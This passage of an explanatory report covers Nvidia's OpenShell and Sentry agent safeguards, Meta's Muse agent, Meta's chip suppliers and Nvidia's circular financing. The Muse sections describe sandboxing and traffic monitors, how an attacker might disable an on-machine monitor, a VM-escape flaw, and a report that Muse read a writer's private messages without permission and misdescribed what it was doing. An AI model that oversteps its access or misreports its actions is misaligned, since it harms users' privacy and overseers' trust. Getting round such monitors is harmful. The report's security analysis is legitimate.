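OpenShell can enforce a rule, but it can't assess whether a permitted action is a good idea. If Muse may spend up to $900 on a trip, it could buy a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong weekend without breaking the rule. According to Microsoft's documentation for its own agent controls, its toolkit determines which actions are allowed, and OpenShell enforces which network addresses the agent can reach. Even with both, someone has to decide in advance what is acceptable, and many personal decisions depend on details that no policy contains.

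Stricter rules would prevent more mistakes but also make Muse less useful. People who have to approve every step may stop reading the requests or stop using the agent.

No one appears to have published an independent security test of either tool. Nvidia cites measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave, but they cover speed, such as how quickly sandboxes start on Vera CPUs. The claim that Sentry can act within milliseconds comes from Nvidia. Outsiders can inspect OpenShell's code, but the software is young, and Nvidia's documentation lists version 0.1.7 as the latest.

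### Has Meta adopted either tool?

On 21 October, five days before the Meta announcement, Nvidia presented the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a published design that combines both tools. The same day, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) listed Meta among the model makers already cooperating on it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This may only mean that agents in OpenShell can use Meta's models. Nvidia's diagram of the design shows Meta's logo in a box of models, with the logos of eight other developers.

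On 1 December, Nvidia named ten American organizations that had adopted OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir and Perplexity. Meta was not on the list, but the list was incomplete, so its absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't adopted OpenShell.

Sentry may be easier for Meta to try because Meta has already said it will deploy BlueField-4, the processor Sentry runs on. But in its October release, Nvidia gives network efficiency and throughput as the reason for that purchase and doesn't connect it with security.

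### What safeguards does Muse already have?

According to Meta, Muse already works much like an agent in OpenShell. Muse runs in a closed container inside each user's virtual machine, and the more sensitive data and services stay outside the container. Administrator rights inside the container don't give Muse administrator rights over the rest of the machine. Muse can use stored passwords but can't see them.

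Sentinel, the separate agent that approves outgoing traffic, does roughly the same job as OpenShell's supervisor. SiliconANGLE reported that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that permits an action and asks the user when it needs permission. Other models check the text going to and from the main model for signs of prompt injection.

| Job | Muse today | Nvidia's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent in a closed space | Container inside a virtual machine | OpenShell's sandbox |
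| Hide passwords | Secure storage outside the container | Placeholders |
| Check outgoing requests | Sentinel | OpenShell's supervisor |
| Look for suspicious text or behavior | Safety models on the same virtual machine | Sentry's models on a separate processor |
| Keep a record | Audit trail for the user | Tamper-evident record for the operator |

Sentinel and Sentry differ mainly in where the monitoring happens. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, though Meta (2026) says it keeps the two apart at the system level. An attacker who took control of the whole machine might be able to disable Sentinel but would still have to get past Sentry, which runs on separate hardware.

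### Criticism of Muse

That kind of attack is plausible. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. In a "VM escape", software breaks out of its virtual machine. Meta fixed the flaw before the public could use Muse, though apparently only shortly before.

Two weeks after the launch, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a flaw that Meta had not yet fixed. Someone had told Meta about it, but Meta had not commented by then.

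The same day, the developer Peter James published *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), a first-hand account of asking Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. He received 6.8 GB, including internal documentation, code, activity logs and key files of a kind that can give access to other computers. The files seem to have come from his own session, and he doesn't claim to have reached anyone else's data. James had asked for the files and connected the account that received them, so the transfer was permitted, but Meta probably didn't want it to happen.

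Other complaints are about privacy. Wilkins's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (2026) reported in October that the public could see sensitive Muse chats without hacking skills. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* also says that Muse misdescribed what it was doing. The TechRadar article covers one person's experience, but it suggests why a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account could be useful.

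Muse may also affect people who have never used it. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) raised the concern that Muse can remember details about its users' friends, family and contacts. Meta's launch announcement promotes Muse's ability to remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations. Two advocacy groups have also criticized Muse. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns in *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* that agents with access to a lot of personal data may behave unexpectedly, and EPIC objects in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* to the amount of data Meta collects.

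Meta's launch documents address some of these concerns in general terms. Users can disconnect a service, tell Muse to forget something, and opt out of having their conversations used to train Meta's models. A user's friend who doesn't use Muse has none of these controls. OpenShell and Sentry wouldn't help that friend much either, because the problem is what Meta chooses to store.

### What WhatsApp already uses

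In February 2026, Meta said it had adopted another Nvidia security technology, Confidential Computing, for private messaging on WhatsApp. The technology protects data from the company that runs the servers, even when that company is Meta.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. An AI model on a server can't summarize a message in that form, but if Meta decrypted it on an ordinary server, its staff might be able to read it. Confidential computing uses special processor features to keep a virtual machine's data out of reach of the rest of the server. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how this works when someone asks for a summary of unread messages:

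1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. This makes it hard to send a particular person's messages to a machine that someone has tampered with.
3. The server's hardware provides a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The phone compares this with an outside log of approved versions, a check known as attestation, and sends nothing if they don't match.
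4. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that Meta can't access.
5. The model writes the summary inside the protected machine, which encrypts it for the phone and keeps no copy of the messages.

The protected machines use CPUs and GPUs with confidential computing features. The 2025 description doesn't name Nvidia, but Nvidia presumably supplies the GPUs. Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, and that someone with physical access to a server might defeat them.

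Confidential computing keeps outsiders from looking into the machine, but an agent inside could still email private data to a stranger, so it would not have protected the bank statement in the earlier example. OpenShell and Sentry address that danger, but they don't by themselves stop the operator from reading the data.

Meta plans to bring similar privacy to Muse. At launch, it promised a "Muse Confidential VM" for later in 2026, which would encrypt a user's whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. This is harder than summarizing WhatsApp messages, because Muse has to remember things and keep working while the user is away. It could also conflict with Sentry, which decrypts an agent's traffic and reads its memory. To use both, Meta would have to find a way for Sentry to inspect Muse without showing Meta the results, or limit what Sentry can see.

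## Does the deal tie Meta to Nvidia?

The October deal probably ties Meta to Nvidia only slightly more than before. Meta also buys AI chips from AMD, designs its own with Broadcom and reportedly rents Google's, and none of the deal's public terms prevent this. The joint engineering on Muse could make Nvidia's chips harder to replace over time, but AMD does similar work with Meta.

### Meta's other sources of chips

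Meta arranged most of its chip supply within two months. It signed an agreement with Nvidia in February and one with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, a week later. News of the Google rental came two days after the AMD deal.

| Supplier | Date (2026) | Size | Main uses at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17 February | "Millions" of GPUs | Training and inference |
| AMD | 24 February | Up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs | Training, inference, and ranking posts and ads |
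| Google | 26 February (reported) | Billions of dollars | Training and running new models |
| Broadcom, for Meta's own chips | 14 April | Over 1 gigawatt at first | Ranking posts and ads, later also generative AI |

The AMD agreement covers several years and several generations of GPUs. AMD (2026) planned to start shipping the first gigawatt of GPUs, customized for Meta, in the second half of 2026. Reuters' *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (2026) estimates the deal's value at up to $60 billion, while Fortune (2026) estimates it at up to $100 billion.

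Meta plans to double its total computing capacity to 14 gigawatts in 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Meta to begin production of in-house AI chip in September* (Hussain, 2026). AMD's GPUs could eventually use six gigawatts, equal to 43% of that total, though their delivery may continue well past 2027.

By late October, Meta had installed AMD's first Helios racks and was testing them, as Dina (2026) reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*. Each rack has 72 GPUs, as many as Nvidia's main Vera Rubin rack. Meta already uses older AMD GPUs for training and for recommending content.

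AMD's CPUs also help run Muse. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that they support the agent's dedicated computing environment, presumably its virtual machines. Nvidia wants Meta to use its Vera CPUs for agents, so it competes directly with AMD for this work.

Meta's own chips are called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). In March, Meta announced four new generations for use by the end of 2027, partly to rely less on outside chip makers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). Meta designed the two most advanced, MTIA 450 and 500, mainly for generative AI inference. They should enter production in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so they can't replace Nvidia's GPUs in Muse before then.

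Broadcom helps Meta with chip design, packaging and networking. Meta (2026) described its commitment of over one gigawatt as the first phase of a larger rollout. Their agreement runs through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026).

Reports disagree about the schedule for Meta's next chip, code-named Iris. Hussain wrote that manufacturing would begin in September 2026, but Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* that Meta hoped to have the chip in its data centers by then. Making advanced chips takes months, so the two reports are unlikely to both be right. Iris is meant for the AI systems on Facebook and Instagram, so it may do little for Muse directly, but it could free some GPUs for other work.

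The Google deal is less certain because reports of it rely on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment to Reuters. *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Meta would rent Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) through its cloud service to train and run new language models. Gülen (2026) pointed out in *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal to rent Google TPUs for AI training* that customers use chips from most of Nvidia's rivals only for simple inference. If Meta trains large models on TPUs, it has an alternative to Nvidia for training, which is usually the hardest work to move.

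Meta was already a Google customer. *Meta Signs $10 Billion-Plus Cloud Deal With Google* (McLaughlin and Huang) reports an earlier six-year agreement covering servers, storage and networking.

### What did AMD and Broadcom buy?

AMD said on 27 October, the day after Nvidia's announcement, that it would invest $1 billion in Meta's share sale. If it bought Class A shares at $625, it got 1.6 million of them, or about 0.06% of Meta.

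Broadcom doesn't appear to have disclosed how much it bought. Deutscher suggested $1 billion, which is what's left of the three companies' $5 billion total after subtracting Nvidia's and AMD's amounts. But that total was nonbinding, so Broadcom may have bought less, or nothing.

Broadcom has had a closer link to Meta than a small shareholding would give it, because its chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board. In April, the companies said he would leave the board when his term ended at the annual meeting and then advise Meta on its chip strategy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026). Nvidia has announced no similar role at Meta for any of its executives.

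### What makes it hard to change suppliers?

Software is probably the biggest obstacle to switching from Nvidia's chips. Engineers usually write AI models in a general framework, but the heaviest calculations depend on kernels, small programs tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia has spent about two decades building CUDA, its platform for writing and running them. A kernel written for CUDA won't run on a TPU, and it usually must be converted and retuned to run well on an AMD GPU.

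Outside developers also tend to support Nvidia first. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running models, focus on Nvidia when a new model comes out and give AMD "passable" support. This matters less to Meta than to a smaller company, because Meta can pay its own engineers to do the work. Chip makers also help, and AMD said its chips could run Meta's Muse Spark Open models on the day the models launched.

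The equipment around the chips also makes switching harder. Meta can't simply put AMD GPUs in a rack wired with Nvidia's NVLink, and different racks may need different power and cooling. AMD explained in a text published by the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) that at gigawatt scale, engineers have to plan power, cooling, networking and software together from the start. Once Meta has built a hall for one type of rack, it could lose months by switching to another.

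Meta's staff also need time to learn a new system. When a training run on thousands of GPUs fails, a team new to the hardware may lose days finding a problem that an experienced team might recognize quickly. Meta has reduced this difficulty by using three generations of AMD GPUs, starting with the MI300X for inference and later the MI350 series for training.

Scarce supply can also keep a buyer with its current supplier, because a company that cancels an order may have to wait a long time to get its place in line back. Changing suppliers doesn't fully avoid the shortage, since TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD and will also make Iris. For now, scarcity probably gives Meta more reason to buy from every supplier than to choose one.

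### What makes it easier?

Portable software lets engineers use much of the same code on different chips. The most important example is PyTorch, a framework that Meta created and much of the industry uses. An engineer writes an instruction such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", and a separate layer of software translates it for the chip. To change chips, Meta can keep most of the model's code and replace that layer, though it may still have to rewrite the custom kernels to make the model run fast.

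Nvidia's rivals are investing in this software layer. AMD works with Meta to improve PyTorch, AMD's ROCm software and Triton, a language for writing kernels that can work on several kinds of chip. Google's *TorchTPU* describes software that runs PyTorch directly on TPUs, with portability as one of its goals. SemiAnalysis expected Google to release the software as open source around October.

Meta also designs its data centers to make hardware easier to change. Its MTIA 400, 450 and 500 chips use the same chassis, racks and network, so Meta can install a newer one in the same space. AMD built Helios on an open rack standard that Meta published. Meta also planned to integrate Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches into its own switching system, according to Verdict, which would give it partial control over Nvidia's networking equipment.

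Competing offers can help Meta even if it never switches from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argued that TPUs are cheap enough for buyers to benefit "even before turning one on", since Nvidia may lower its prices to keep those customers. Bloomberg estimated in February that Meta provides about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, which would now be roughly $42 billion a year. A 5% discount would save Meta $2.1 billion a year. Nvidia's $3 billion investment is a single payment, and Meta has to give Nvidia shares of the same value in return.

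### Does the stake buy loyalty?

The deal doesn't appear to tie Meta to Nvidia. Nvidia's announcement contains no promise by Meta to buy only from Nvidia or to buy a minimum number of chips, and no promise by Nvidia to serve Meta first. Press accounts of Meta's offering documents don't mention such terms either. The companies could have put them in an unpublished supply contract, but any obligation would then come from that contract, not from Nvidia's shares in Meta.

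Meta also had plenty of other buyers. Investors ordered about five times as many common shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. That suggests orders of around $125 billion, and Nvidia's $3 billion would be 2.4% of that. Some investors probably ordered more than they wanted because they expected to get only part of their order. Even so, Meta could almost certainly have sold the shares without Nvidia, so it had little reason to offer Nvidia anything in return.

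Nvidia's stake is too small to let it put much pressure on Meta after the deal, even by threatening to sell the shares. Meta also works openly with Nvidia's rival AMD. In AMD's announcement, Zuckerberg called the company "a key partner" in providing the computing power for Meta's frontier models.

Nvidia may have invested simply because chip makers want their customers to have enough money. Bob Lang of Explosive Options told MarketWatch that they "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers' ability to raise funds. Nvidia could benefit from Meta's spending even if some of the money went to AMD. The investment may also have earned Nvidia some goodwill, which could help when Meta chooses between two similar offers, but probably not when one chip is clearly cheaper.

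No competition authority or lawyer appears to have commented publicly on whether the deal could harm competition.

### Why AMD's warrant creates a stronger incentive

AMD's February agreement gives Meta a much stronger financial reason to stay with a supplier than Nvidia's investment does. AMD issued Meta a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each.

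Meta earns the right to these shares in stages. The first part vests after AMD ships the first gigawatt of GPUs, and more vests as Meta's purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, and Meta must meet technical and commercial targets before it can use the warrant.

Suppose that AMD's shares are worth $200, that the warrant vests evenly, and that Meta meets all the other conditions. Each gigawatt would then earn Meta 26.7 million shares:

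160,000,000 ÷ 6 × $200 = $5.3 billion

If six gigawatts cost $60 billion, the shares work like a 53% discount. At $100 billion, the discount is 32%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed share price, but they show why Cape Fear Advisors treats warrants as a way for AI suppliers to lower their prices.

| | Nvidia's shares in Meta | AMD's warrant for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives shares | Nvidia | Meta |
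| Maximum size | About 0.2% of Meta | About 10% of AMD |
| Price per share | $625, the public offering price | $0.01 |
| Linked to chip purchases | Not as far as is known | Yes |
| Meta's reward for buying more chips | None | More AMD shares |

If Meta moved an order from Nvidia to AMD, Nvidia would still own the same number of Meta shares, and Meta would come closer to earning more AMD shares. The warrant also gives Meta a reason to help AMD succeed, for example by improving its software, because Meta gains if AMD's share price rises. But the incentive could weaken if AMD's shares did badly, since part of the warrant might never vest.

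The investment barely changes Nvidia's incentives. Nvidia has good reasons to treat Meta well, but they come mainly from its chip sales. If its chips helped Meta earn an extra $1 billion in profit, Nvidia's share of that profit would be about $1.9 million. It would earn hundreds of millions of dollars from selling Meta another $1 billion of chips.

AMD's $1 billion purchase of Meta shares is separate from the warrant and works much like Nvidia's investment. The warrant could dilute the stakes of AMD's other shareholders. AMD's shares still rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the announcement, so investors seem to have thought the extra sales were worth the dilution.

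### Could joint engineering bind Meta more?

The joint work on Muse could create a stronger tie than Nvidia's shares in Meta, because it affects what each task costs. Suppose a Muse task costs Meta 10 cents on either Nvidia's or AMD's chips, and engineers from the two companies then cut the cost on Nvidia's chips to 7 cents. AMD would have to become 30% cheaper to compete, unless someone did similar work for its chips.

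How much of this advantage Nvidia keeps depends on what the engineers change. Teaching Muse to finish a task with fewer model calls would make it cheaper to run on any chip, while writing kernels for Vera Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic would lower the cost only on Nvidia's chips. In the example, if 2 of the 3 cents saved came from general improvements, the cost on AMD's chips would fall to 8 cents, and AMD would have only 1 cent to make up.

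AMD works at least as closely with Meta on engineering as Nvidia does. AMD and Meta agree on requirements while AMD is still designing its chips, and their work will influence AMD's next generation, the MI500 series. Nvidia's October announcement is mostly about using products Nvidia already sells. A GPU customized for Meta could also tie Meta to AMD, since Meta would have helped tailor it to its own models.

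Meta can limit its dependence on Nvidia by keeping a second version of its most important software ready for another supplier's chips. This takes engineering time, and the second version may run more slowly. But Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on chips, so the effort is probably worthwhile, especially for Muse, where a small saving on each task could add up across millions of users.

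## How does circular financing work, and how exposed is Nvidia?

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer, and the customer spends it on the supplier's products. Nvidia now does this on a large scale. It could probably absorb losing every stake it bought in the first nine months of its financial year. A lasting fall in chip sales would hurt it more. Outsiders can't easily tell how much its guarantees might cost.

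### What the terms mean

Vendor financing is any help a supplier gives its customers to pay for its products. It is common and often harmless. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft makers sometimes help airlines pay for planes.

Circular financing is vendor financing in which the supplier expects its money to come back as sales. The US Federal Reserve discussed it in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. According to Fan (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the Fed says "circular financing" arises from the combination of two practices that often occur together. A GPU maker guarantees the chips' future value, which helps a smaller company borrow to buy them, and the GPU maker or a large cloud company also buys shares in the borrower.

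Most press accounts use the term more loosely, for any case in which a chip maker buys shares in a customer. Whether such a deal is circular is hard to tell, because the customer mixes the chip maker's money with money from other sources. Suppose a startup raises $10 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from other investors, and spends $20 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's money could have paid for half of those chips or for none of them. One useful test is whether the startup would have bought as many chips without Nvidia's investment, but outsiders can rarely know.

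### A $10 billion example

Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares in a customer. The customer spends all of it on chips that cost the supplier $3 billion to make. Leaving out taxes and other expenses, the supplier's accounts change as follows:

| Step | Cash | Revenue | Profit | Shares held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the chips | −$3 billion | – | – | – |
| Buys shares in the customer | −$10 billion | – | – | $10 billion |
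| Sells the chips to the customer | +$10 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion | – |
| **Total** | **−$3 billion** | **$10 billion** | **$7 billion** | **$10 billion** |

The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion because it has, in effect, swapped chips for shares. An ordinary sale would have produced the same revenue and profit and raised its cash by $7 billion.

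Whether the profit turns out to be real depends on the shares:

| | Shares double in value | Shares keep their value | Customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $20 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| Later gain or loss | +$10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion |
| Profit over the whole period | $17 billion | $7 billion | −$3 billion |

If the customer thrives, the supplier's investment gains value and the customer will probably buy more chips with its own money. If the customer fails, the supplier loses only the $3 billion it spent making the chips, even though it invested $10 billion. A supplier with a high profit margin can afford to take this risk many times.

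However, the $3 billion understates the loss when chips are scarce. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the supplier would have made a $7 billion profit instead of a $3 billion loss, so the failed deal leaves it $10 billion worse off. In a glut, the supplier would have struggled to sell the chips at all, so it gives up much less by trading them for doubtful shares. Circular deals are therefore most tempting when real demand is weak, which is also when the resulting sales figures are most misleading.

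The timing can mislead investors too. The supplier reports the revenue when it delivers the chips, but a loss on the shares may come years later. That loss appears below operating profit, so investors who look only at sales and operating profit would miss it.

Accounting rules limit how much revenue a supplier can report from such deals. If a supplier pays a customer more than it gets in return, American rules generally treat the excess as a discount. If the shares in the example were worth only $8 billion, the supplier should report $8 billion of revenue. But a private startup's shares have no market price, so their value is partly a matter of judgment.

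### Four ways to support a customer

A supplier can help a customer pay by buying its shares, lending it money, guaranteeing its debts, or promising to buy whatever it can't sell to others.

| Form of support | Cash needed at the start | If the customer thrives | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | All of it | The supplier shares in the gains | It can lose the whole stake |
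| Loan | All of it, or chips delivered on credit | It gets interest and its money back | It recovers part, ahead of shareholders |
| Guarantee | None | It pays nothing and may earn a fee | It pays lenders or landlords what the customer can't |
| Promise to buy unused capacity | None | It pays nothing | It pays for computing it may not need |

A lender can lose as much as a shareholder but gains much less if the customer succeeds. In return, the lender has a claim on the customer's assets. This claim protects a chip maker less than it seems to, because a failed AI company's main assets are often second-hand chips.

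Guarantees are the hardest of the four to assess. Suppose a bank lends a customer $8 billion toward $10 billion of chips, and the chip maker promises that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion after three years. The chip maker receives $10 billion in cash immediately. It owes nothing if the used chips later sell for $5 billion, but it owes $3 billion if they sell for $1 billion.

Used chips would probably fall that far only if demand for AI had weakened or a much better chip had come out. In the first case, the chip maker would have to pay on many guarantees while its own sales were falling. It can't spread its risk like a company that insures houses in different cities, which can expect only a few to burn down in any year.

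Guarantees also barely show up in the accounts at first. The guarantor usually records an estimate of the guarantee's cost, which may be a small part of the maximum, and describes the rest in the notes. According to Fan, the Fed concluded that companies making such deals may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest.

According to Fed figures reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, seven companies, including Nvidia and Meta, had signed leases worth more than $1 trillion that hadn't started yet. They also had over $2 trillion in residual value guarantees, like the one in the example, and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

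The $3 trillion figure is a poor measure of circular financing, though. It includes leases on data centers that the companies want for their own use, as well as guarantees at their maximum value. The Fed warns that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt.

A promise to buy unused capacity is probably the mildest form of support, because the supplier gets something for its money. Nvidia made such a promise to CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers with Nvidia chips. Under a September 2025 order, Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion, or a little under $1 billion a year. Nvidia can use the computers for its own research, but the promise would cost it most when nobody else wanted them.

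### What happened to Lucent and Nortel?

Critics of Nvidia often compare it with Lucent and Nortel, the two largest North American makers of telephone equipment in the late 1990s. A 1996 law had opened the US telephone market to more competition, and dozens of new companies raised money to build networks. Many had few customers and no profits. Lucent and Nortel competed for these companies' orders partly by lending them the money to buy equipment.

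| | Lucent | Nortel |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees promised to customers, 2000 | $8.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| As a percentage of that year's revenue | 24% | 10% |
| Revenue in 2000 | About $34 billion | About $30 billion |
| Revenue in 2002 | About $12 billion | About $11 billion |
| What became of it | Merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 | Filed for bankruptcy in 2009 |

One of Lucent's customers was Winstar, which connected office buildings to telephone and internet networks by radio. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. When investors stopped funding such companies in 2000 and 2001, Winstar could no longer pay its debts. Lucent refused to lend it more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

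Such a relationship can also distort sales. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its quarterly sales targets. Lucent had to return about $188 million that Winstar had paid it shortly before the bankruptcy, plus interest.

Bad loans caused only part of the damage. Lucent's yearly revenue fell by about $22 billion in two years, almost three times the total it had promised to lend or guarantee. Even if every customer had repaid in full, Lucent would still have lost most of its sales, because healthy telephone companies also cut their spending when they found they had built too much. Both companies also had other problems, including accounting scandals, so vendor financing can't explain their whole decline.

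### Where does the comparison with Nvidia hold?

Some of Nvidia's customers look a lot like Winstar. AI startups and the newer cloud companies spend far more than they earn, depend on investors to keep going, and use equipment that loses value quickly. If investors lost confidence, these customers would stop ordering at about the same time, and their used chips would compete with Nvidia's new ones.

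The scale of investment is similar too. Fan reports that, according to the Fed, data center spending may soon grow faster than telecom spending did in the 1990s. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that the US buildout will require about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US economic output a year. That is a larger share than the country's canal, railroad or telecom booms required.

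The comparison with Lucent is weaker for Nvidia's largest customers. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were very profitable before the AI boom and could survive its end. Lucent had large, healthy customers too, but the new telephone companies were an important source of its growth.

However, these big buyers' finances are weakening. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined cash from operations for the first time. The Fed also says that strong cash flow limited the big cloud companies' need to borrow only until this year.

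Nvidia is much stronger financially than Lucent was in 2000, when Lucent was short of cash and had to borrow while it was lending to others. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) describes a study of ten large American technology companies from 2018 to early 2026, which found that data center builders increasingly rely on debt while chip makers pay for their expansion from their own earnings.

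Nvidia also mostly buys shares, whereas Lucent mostly made loans. This can make the customer safer, since it never has to repay the money, but if the customer went bankrupt, Nvidia would be among the last to get anything back. Another difference is how much customers use what they buy. Much of the optical fiber that telephone companies laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years, whereas AI companies still complain that they have too few chips. That could change once the data centers now under construction open.

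### What has Nvidia paid, and what has it only promised?

Headlines about Nvidia's deals often add up cash, conditional promises and unconfirmed reports. The table separates them for its best-known deals with customers.

| Company | Share purchases | Other promises and reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | A letter of intent for up to $100 billion (September 2025), which the smaller deal replaced; a guarantee of $250 billion, reported in July 2026 |
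| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | – |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion, January 2026 | Purchase of unsold capacity until 2032, initially worth $6.3 billion |
| Nebius | $2 billion, announced in March 2026 | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Amount not disclosed, March 2026 | – |

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI shows that an investment can turn out much smaller than the amount first announced. In September 2025, the two companies signed a letter of intent, a statement of plans that usually binds neither side. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that it might never sign a final agreement. It then invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, through an ordinary share purchase that didn't depend on OpenAI installing more systems.

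The original plan was the more circular of the two, because the money would have followed the chip orders. Even so, Nvidia would have covered only a minority of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. For 10 gigawatts, that makes:

10 × $41 billion = $410 billion, of which about $273 billion for equipment

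Nvidia's $100 billion would have paid for about 24% of the total, or 37% of the equipment. OpenAI would have needed another $310 billion from its own revenue, lenders and other investors. A supplier's investment can help raise such sums, since it may persuade others that the project will go ahead. Nvidia's investment could therefore increase its sales by more than the amount it puts in.

The $250 billion guarantee matters more than anything else in the table, but it is also the least certain, because it is unclear whether Nvidia ever agreed to it on the reported terms. A guarantee of that size would be about 31 times Lucent's commitments in 2000. It would equal 54% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at the latest quarter's rate, while Lucent's commitments equaled 24% of its revenue. Without the guarantee, Nvidia's support for its customers looks smaller than Lucent's relative to sales.

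In Anthropic's deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's money could therefore come back to it through Microsoft, without Anthropic buying any chips directly. Such indirect routes make circular financing hard to measure, because Nvidia would record only a sale to Microsoft or to a company that builds Microsoft's servers.

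Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, owns part of the company and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. CoreWeave has also borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips. If demand for rented computing fell, Nvidia could lose chip sales, lose money on its stake and have to pay for unused capacity at the same time.

Nvidia also invests in companies that aren't customers. In 2025, for example, it put $5 billion into Intel, which mainly makes its own processors. Nvidia may have wanted Intel as a partner or future manufacturer, and Intel is unlikely to spend much of that money on Nvidia's GPUs.

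### How much could Nvidia lose?

The best single measure of Nvidia's exposure is the $58.1 billion it spent on other companies' shares in nine months. If it paid in full for its OpenAI and Anthropic shares during that time, those two companies account for $40 billion of the total, or more than two-thirds.

If Nvidia's revenue in all three quarters had matched the latest quarter's $115.8 billion, the nine-month total would be $347 billion, and the share purchases would equal 17% of that. The true percentage must be higher because Nvidia's sales were lower in the earlier quarters. This percentage doesn't measure how much of Nvidia's revenue is circular, because the companies that received the money also spend on staff, electricity and other suppliers' chips, and some may hold the cash for years.

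To estimate the possible losses roughly, we can assume that Nvidia keeps 70% of its revenue after paying to make its chips, as in the earlier example, which would leave about $81 billion a quarter before other expenses. Its actual margin has been slightly higher in recent years.

| What goes wrong | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Every share bought in the nine months becomes worthless | $58 billion, once |
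| Chip sales fall by 20% | $16 billion a quarter, or $65 billion a year |
| Chip sales fall by 50% | $41 billion a quarter, or $162 billion a year |
| A $250 billion guarantee exists, and Nvidia has to pay 40% of it | $100 billion, possibly over many years |

Nvidia could cover the loss of all those shares with about nine weeks of gross profit. A 20% fall in sales would cost it more than that within a year, and would keep reducing profit while demand stayed low. As with Lucent, the lost sales would probably do more damage than the bad investments. The two would also tend to happen together, because AI companies order fewer chips when their shares collapse.

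Nvidia depends on a few buyers. In the quarter ending in October 2025, four direct customers provided 61% of its revenue. Some of these may have been manufacturers that build servers for several cloud companies, so the figure doesn't show exactly who uses the chips. But if one of the largest buyers stopped buying chips for a year, Nvidia would lose far more revenue than if a startup it had invested in went bankrupt.

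### Is the demand real?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, wrote in November 2025 that final demand for AI was "ridiculously small" and that suppliers were funding almost all customers.

The second part of that claim was wrong when he made it. The five big cloud companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's paper spent over $400 billion in 2025, and most of it came from their own businesses. Nvidia couldn't have funded more than a small part of that.

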